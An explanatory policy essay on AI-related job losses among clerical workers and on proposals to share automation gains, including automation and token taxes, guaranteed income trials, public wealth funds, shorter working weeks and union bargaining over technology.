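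Advance warning seems to help displaced workers less than one might hope. About 45% of long-serving workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 received written notice, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no significant difference in re-employment rates between them and those who received none.

U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced a bill in March 2026 to create an "Economy of the Future Commission", which would recommend policies on retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes, according to JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data*. The commission itself would not help people who lose their jobs while it deliberates.

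### When there are too few jobs to train for

Training can qualify people for jobs, but it doesn't ensure that employers create them. The study of 1.6 million training periods supports this objection, because the gains for every group came mainly from the study's most recent years, when employers were short of workers. Its explanation is that a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over. Hiring has been weak in 2026, so people finishing a course now may gain less than those trainees did.

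Even a randomised trial can overstate how much a training programme raises total employment. If a hospital has one vacancy and hires a graduate of the programme instead of an applicant who lost the lottery, the hire counts as a success in the trial, although total employment hasn't changed. This hardly matters with a few hundred trainees in a large city, but it could matter a great deal with hundreds of thousands of clerks applying for the same kinds of work.

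Pay could fall too. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerks moving into child care, which has little exposure to AI but where it could become harder to earn a living if many of them arrived together. Practical nursing is partly protected from this because it requires a licence, but that requirement also keeps out clerks who can't afford a year without wages.

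## Proposals for sharing the gains of automation

When an employer replaces a clerk with software, the savings may go to owners as profit, to customers as lower prices, to the remaining staff as higher pay, or to the software company if it charges enough to keep most of them. Retraining and wage insurance help the clerk find other work but don't change who gets the savings. Four kinds of proposal would change this, through taxes, cash payments, public ownership, or shorter hours and bargaining.

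### Who receives the gains now

The labour share in American business fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the peak at 66.2%, at the end of 1960.

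Commerce Department figures, which cover the whole economy, show a lower share for workers. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). These figures exclude what self-employed people earn from their own work, which the BLS estimates and includes. Americans earn over $30 trillion a year, so one percentage point is worth more than $300 billion, or nearly $1,800 per job.

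Economists disagree about how much of the decline in labour's share of income is due to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates to 2017 give automation a large role, but they may also reflect other causes. The timing suggests that AI has played little part so far. Phillips reports that the business labour share was already mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards, so most of the fall came before chatbots. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who thinks the economy's recent productivity gains also predate AI. Older kinds of automation could still have contributed to the decline.

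Future gains from AI could go mostly to its customers or mostly to its owners. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far. According to Reuters, he thinks much depends on competition between AI companies. If competition makes AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", many people will share the gains, but if a few companies dominate, their owners will take most of them. A tax on AI companies' profits, or a public stake in the companies, would raise a lot of money only if a few companies dominate.

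The table lists the main American measures of 2025 and 2026.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Full, immediate tax deduction for business equipment | Makes it cheaper to invest in equipment and some software | Law since July 2025 |
| Trump Accounts | Gives $1,000 in shares to each American child born from 2025 to 2028 | Law since July 2025 |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Senator Bernie Sanders) | Takes half the shares of AI companies and pays dividends to the public | Bill, June 2026 |
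| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Representative Greg Casar and two others) | Taxes AI companies to create jobs | Bill, August 2026 |
| AI Horizon Fund (Senator Mark Kelly) | Taxes technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits | Bill, September 2026 |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Senator Ron Wyden) | Doubles unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps | Bill, October 2026 |

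The two laws were part of the same tax act, and neither was a response to job losses from AI. The tax deduction rewards firms for automating.

### Taxing software more and labour less

The United States has long taxed labour more heavily than software and equipment. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5%, or 33.5% if it includes the welfare benefits people lose when they earn more. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the drop from 2000 to the 2010s came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

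The study estimated that the best rates would be 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital. Suppose an employer is choosing between a clerk and software under each set of rates. The clerk will do the job for $34,000 a year after tax. The software loses $35,000 of its value each year, and its owner wants a return of $6,500 a year after tax. The tax on capital applies only to the return.

| | Rates of the 2010s | Best rates in the study |
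|---|---|---|
| Tax on labour | 25.5% | 18.22% |
| Tax on the return from software | 10% | 26.65% |
| Yearly cost of the clerk | $45,638 | $41,575 |
| Yearly cost of the software | $42,222 | $43,862 |

The employer replaces the clerk with software under the old tax rates but keeps her under the new ones. Most of the difference comes from the lower tax on labour. If the government raised only the tax on capital, the software would cost $43,862 and the clerk $45,638, so she would still lose her job.

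Acemoglu and colleagues also considered an automation tax, charged only when capital takes over tasks that people do comparatively well. With other taxes unchanged, they put the best rate at 10.15%, which would raise the cost of the software in the example to about $46,500, enough to save the job. They estimated that this tax would raise employment by 1.14%, compared with 4.02% for moving to the best tax rates on labour and capital.

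Taxes of this size matter only for so-so automation, where the clerk and the software cost about the same. If an AI service did her work for $5,000 a year, neither set of rates would save her job. Many offices rent AI by the month, and a business can already deduct the fee in full, just as it deducts wages. Ending the special deduction for equipment would affect such an office only indirectly, by raising costs for the companies that own the data centres. A public school pays no tax on profits, so the deduction doesn't affect its choice, though the taxes on its secretary's wages do.

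In a comment published with the study, Lawrence Katz, an economist at Harvard, objected that the tax would be hard to apply. Tax officials can tell software from buildings, but they can't easily tell software that replaces a clerk from software that helps her, and firms would relabel their purchases to avoid the tax. He thought subsidising the wages of workers at risk would be more practical. He also cited French evidence that automation increased employment in industries facing foreign competition. This evidence is a reason for caution in taxing automation at call centres, which compete with centres abroad, but a weaker reason for caution in taxing it at school offices.

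Eric Zwick, who also commented on the study, questioned its assumption about how strongly investors respond to taxes. The stronger the response, the lower the best tax on capital. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that a 1% rise in the share of returns investors keep after tax increases the supply of capital by 0.65%, while Zwick pointed to estimates between 6% and 14%. The recommended rates also changed a good deal before publication. An earlier version, summarised in Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), recommended 9% for labour and 22% for capital. Both versions recommend taxing labour less than capital, and that conclusion is more reliable than either pair of rates.

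The Tax Foundation, a think tank, objects that the study leaves out the productive work people can do once a machine frees them from a task such as running a checkout. The criticism is fair where other employers are hiring, but earnings records show that many laid-off workers never fully recover their old pay.

Acemoglu told Brookings that correcting the tax rates would leave decisions about automation to firms and remove only an artificial incentive. This largely answers Katz's practical objection, because officials wouldn't have to judge what each program does, but the objection still applies to the separate automation tax.

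Other economists have asked whether a tax on robots should be used to reduce inequality. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, found that some tax was justified but that the best rate might fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises. Given current American income taxes, they estimated the best rate at between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. Werning said they had started with all the conditions that could potentially justify a large tax. The estimate is for robots, which mostly affect manual workers, so it may not apply to office software. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs consider switching to manual ones. A secretary considering becoming a care aide would be an example.

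Governments have little experience with taxes on automation. South Korea's "robot tax", the first of its kind, was really a cut in a tax credit for investing in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an evaluation that found the cut might be a cost-effective way to create jobs, but also notes doubts in other research about whether governments can define and administer taxes on robots.

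### Taxing the use of AI

AI companies often charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a token tax is the only automation tax that both depends on how much AI people use and can be audited well. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Elizabeth Warren is a leading supporter of AI taxes in the Senate, and plans in Congress range from token taxes to a tax on data centres' energy use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

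Representative Casar's bill would tax large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. A company that runs a freely available model itself would also pay the tax if it used the model to cut staff costs. The money would go to a new agency that funds work in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

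A 3% tax on AI services would replace little of the revenue that governments lose when a clerk loses her job. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). At the payroll and income tax rates used by Acemoglu and colleagues, a general secretary on the median wage generates about $12,000 a year in tax. If her employer replaced her with a $5,000 AI service, the 3% tax would raise $150. Taxes on the employer's extra profit might recover some of the rest, but Ramzanali notes that current law taxes capital more lightly than labour.

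Linking the rate to unemployment is a sensible way to raise more money in a crisis, but the rate might not rise if clerical jobs disappear gradually through retirements, because such losses barely affect unemployment. Wyden's bill, described in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, has a similar trigger, so it has the same weakness.

Token taxes also fall equally on AI that replaces clerks and AI that helps them. A nurse who uses a model to summarise notes would pay the same rate as a company that has closed its call centre. Ramzanali lists a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers among the alternatives, but these require the government to know why a job disappeared. Since March 2025 New York State has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, and in the first few months none said it was. Taxing employers who say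 yes would make honest answers even less likely. The best argument for a cruder tax on all AI use is that it doesn't depend on those answers.

A tax on profits avoids the need to measure automation, but may not slow it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that firms automate too much because each ignores the sales that other firms lose when laid-off workers spend less. In its model, a profit tax doesn't correct this. If replacing a clerk raises a firm's profit from $100,000 to $110,000, a 30% tax leaves it with $77,000 instead of $70,000, so it still replaces her. A charge on each automated task could change the decision. A profit tax is therefore better for raising money without discouraging useful software, while a charge per task is better for keeping people in their jobs.

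Kelly's bill would tax AI companies' excess profits, AI use and digital advertising. Its AI Horizon Fund would also start with $30 billion of public money, to be repaid later, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Unemployment benefits would replace at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. For a general secretary on the median wage, that is about $690 a week, or $17,800 in total. Kelly's office did not tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise.

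Companies could also avoid a national tax by moving their profits or their AI services abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes tax havens as the likely result unless countries cooperate.

### Cash payments

A universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum, whether or not they work. A guaranteed income would pay a regular sum to people below an income limit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that many people would probably need long-term income support if AI permanently reduced demand for labour. He suggested a universal basic income as one option, paid for by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

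OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran the largest American trial of guaranteed income in recent years. From late 2020, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random. All were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and their average household income was just under $30,000 a year.

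Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who received $1,000 a month were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week, or eight days a year. They earned about $1,500 a year less, but the $12,000 in annual payments still left them roughly $10,500 better off. Their partners also worked slightly less.

Supporters hoped the money would let people hold out for better jobs or retrain. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs, and only the youngest showed some sign of getting more education. This fits the earlier finding that severance pay lengthens a job search without noticeably raising the next wage. On this evidence, cash would protect a displaced clerk from hardship but probably wouldn't get her a better job.

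A German trial that ended in 2024 gave about 120 people €1,200 a month for three years and found no drop in working hours. All the recipients lived alone, and the trial was too small to detect a change as modest as the American one.

Neither trial can show how a permanent payment to a whole country would affect work. People who know the money will stop after three years have a reason to keep their jobs. A national scheme would also need higher taxes, which the people in the trials didn't have to pay.

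Paying $1,000 a month to every adult in the United States, about 270 million people, would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or about 60% of what the federal government collected in 2025. This gross cost exaggerates the burden, because most people would get much of their own tax money back. Americans report roughly $16 trillion of income a year on their tax returns, and an extra 20% tax on all of it would pay for the scheme. A general secretary earning $47,540 a year would pay about $9,500 and receive $12,000, a gain of about $2,500, while anyone earning over $60,000 would pay more than they received.

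This calculation assumes that nobody works less because of the new tax. But the secretary would keep 20 cents less of each extra dollar she earned, and some people would cut their hours or retire early, so the tax would have to be higher.

AI taxes at the rates now before Congress couldn't fund such a scheme. If taxable AI revenue were $100 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise $3 billion, or about $11 per adult. The taxes could do much more for a small group. Paying $1,000 a month to one person for each of the 752,100 clerical jobs the BLS expects to disappear by 2035 would cost about $9 billion a year. But as with automation adjustment assistance, it would be difficult to decide who qualifies.

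Opponents also object that people would work less, as they did in the OpenResearch trial. This is a problem when employers are short of staff, but it matters less in the situation Amodei describes, where employers want fewer workers than are available. A universal income is therefore a much better response to permanent job scarcity than to the losses in the BLS forecast, which leave plenty of jobs in other occupations.

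American governments have passed only small schemes. Cook County, which includes Chicago, set aside $7.5 million for guaranteed income in its 2026 budget. That would pay 1,250 people $500 a month for a year, the same monthly amount the county paid in its earlier pilot. Several states, including Iowa and Idaho, have banned local programmes of this kind.

### Public wealth funds and capital accounts

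If income is moving from workers to owners, another way to share it is to give everyone a share of ownership. In 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, according to Roll Call. President Trump has also talked of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies.

Sanders's bill is the most detailed plan. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of half their shares, which would go into a fund. The fund could not sell the shares, but each year it could spend up to 5% of their average market value on dividends for the public and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders estimates that the dividend would start at about $1,000 per person.

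That estimate holds only if the companies are very profitable. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million people would take $340 billion a year. If the shares paid dividends of 5% a year, the fund would need $6.8 trillion worth of them. Because the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to be worth $13.6 trillion and pay $680 billion a year in dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

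Alaska's Permanent Fund provides the best evidence on how a public dividend works. Since the late 1970s, the state has put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the fund. Since 1982, it has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident, including children. All recipients get the same amount, which was $1,000 in 2025.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied how Alaska's dividend affected work by comparing the state with a mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. They found no fall in employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people cut their hours, while residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. The OpenResearch trial could not have detected this extra hiring, because it paid too few people in any one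 place to increase local demand. But Alaska's dividend is about a twelfth of the OpenResearch payment, so the Alaska results don't show what people would do if they received enough to live on.

Alaska's dividend has also depended on politics. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help cover a state budget deficit, and politicians have argued over its size ever since. A displaced clerk could not count on a national dividend staying the same for fifteen years.

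Alaska already owned its oil when it set up the fund, whereas Congress would have to take shares from private investors. Investors might then put less money into American AI companies, in case the government took shares in future companies too. Sanders's bill includes rules to stop companies moving abroad, but it can't make people invest. Buying the shares would avoid this problem, though the government would have to borrow or tax to pay for them.

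One advantage of a fund over a fixed tax is that the fund's shares would be worth most if AI companies captured much of the income that workers used to earn, which is when people would most need the money. But if competition makes AI cheap, the gains will go to businesses that use AI and to their customers. A fund would get some of those gains if it owned shares in the whole stock market, rather than only in AI companies.

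Sanders also wants the public to have voting shares, so that the fund's board could block decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. The board would face a conflict of interest, since the dividends it paid the public would depend on companies selling as much automation as possible.

With a capital account, each person owns their own investments instead of a share in a common fund. Amodei mentions universal capital accounts as an alternative to basic income. Trump Accounts, a limited version that has become law, are for children and do nothing for a secretary who is 48 today. If the government's $1,000 deposit grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. Families and employers can add money, so children in richer families will probably end up with more.

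Even a dividend of $1,000 a year would cover only about an eighth of the $7,600 a general secretary would lose each year from a 16% pay cut. Ownership that pays this much would share gains with everybody, but displaced workers would still need separate help.

### Shorter hours

Workers can also take the gains of automation as free time. Suppose AI saves a secretary eight hours of work in a 40-hour week. If she works 32 hours for the same weekly pay, her hourly wage rises by a quarter, from about $22.90 to $28.60. Her employer gets the same work done for the same wages, but it saves no money by using the software and still has to pay for it.

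Sanders introduced a bill in 2024 to make 32 hours the standard American working week without loss of pay. It has not become law. Spain's lower house rejected a government bill for a 37.5-hour week in September 2025.

In most trials of shorter hours, the employers volunteered. In a study published in 2025, Wen Fan and colleagues followed nearly 2,900 employees at 141 organisations in six countries for six months after they moved to a four-day week at full pay. The employees reported less burnout and better health than staff at 12 companies that had not made the change. Companies that expect a shorter week to go badly don't sign up for these trials, so the results may be better than a law requiring a shorter week would produce.

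South Cambridgeshire District Council in England gives more direct evidence about office work. In January 2023 it let its desk-based staff do their work in four days a week for full pay. Researchers from three British universities found that 22 of the 24 services they measured had improved or stayed about the same. The two that got worse were rent collection and the time taken to let empty council houses. Fewer staff left, which saved money on agency workers, and the council made the change permanent in 2025. The study had no comparison council, and the pandemic had disrupted some of the earlier figures.

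The council asked staff to cut meetings and reorganise their work rather than relying on AI to free a whole day. In the largest randomised trial of Copilot, workers saved about 1.4 hours a week on email, far less than the eight needed to shorten a 40-hour week to 32. Newer tools can do more, but an employer that promised a four-day week based on AI alone would be counting on much larger savings than the trial found.

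Some supporters also expect shorter hours to spread the remaining work among more people. This assumes that the amount of work stays fixed when its cost goes up. In a 1999 study, Jennifer Hunt examined German industries where unions had negotiated a shorter week from 1985 onwards. Hourly pay rose enough to keep monthly pay about the same, but employment did not increase. If AI has reduced the work by a fifth, a shorter week needn't raise an employer's costs, so the German result is less relevant. It is still a good reason not to expect new jobs from a law that cuts everyone's hours before the savings appear.

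### Bargaining over technology

Unions can negotiate over how an employer introduces AI as well as over working hours. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, launched a programme in October 2025 that calls for stronger bargaining rights over AI.

A dispute at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows how bargaining can work. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and managers were answering phones to keep up. Australian law requires every company-wide union agreement to include a duty to consult staff about major changes. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted that it had not properly considered its needs, apologised and let the staff keep their jobs.

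The union won partly because the software wasn't yet good enough to do the work. A duty to consult helps expose that kind of mistake, but it might not have saved the jobs if calls really had fallen.

A 1987 German agreement covers office employees in much of the public sector whose jobs are removed by new technology or reorganisation. The employer must first look for an equivalent post. It must also pay for retraining if the new post requires it, and protect the employee's pay for a time if the post is in a lower grade. The employer that gains from the technology therefore bears much of the cost of the change. A large public body can do this more easily than a small firm because it has many other posts to offer.

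Lawmakers can give workers similar protection without a union agreement. A New York law signed in December 2024 prevents state agencies from using AI to displace their employees or cut their hours. It doesn't cover private offices, where most clerks work. Unions would also struggle to protect those clerks, because only about one American worker in ten belongs to one.

Agreements that protect current staff can leave fewer jobs for people who haven't been hired yet. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that German workers were no more likely to lose their jobs when their industries installed robots, and many moved to new tasks with the same employer. The loss of factory jobs came entirely from hiring fewer young people. An office that promised never to lay off a clerk could still shrink this way, and the young people it didn't hire would have no union to represent them. Unions could ask for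 a minimum number of trainee posts as well as protection from layoffs, but an employer will agree only if there is still work for trainees to do.
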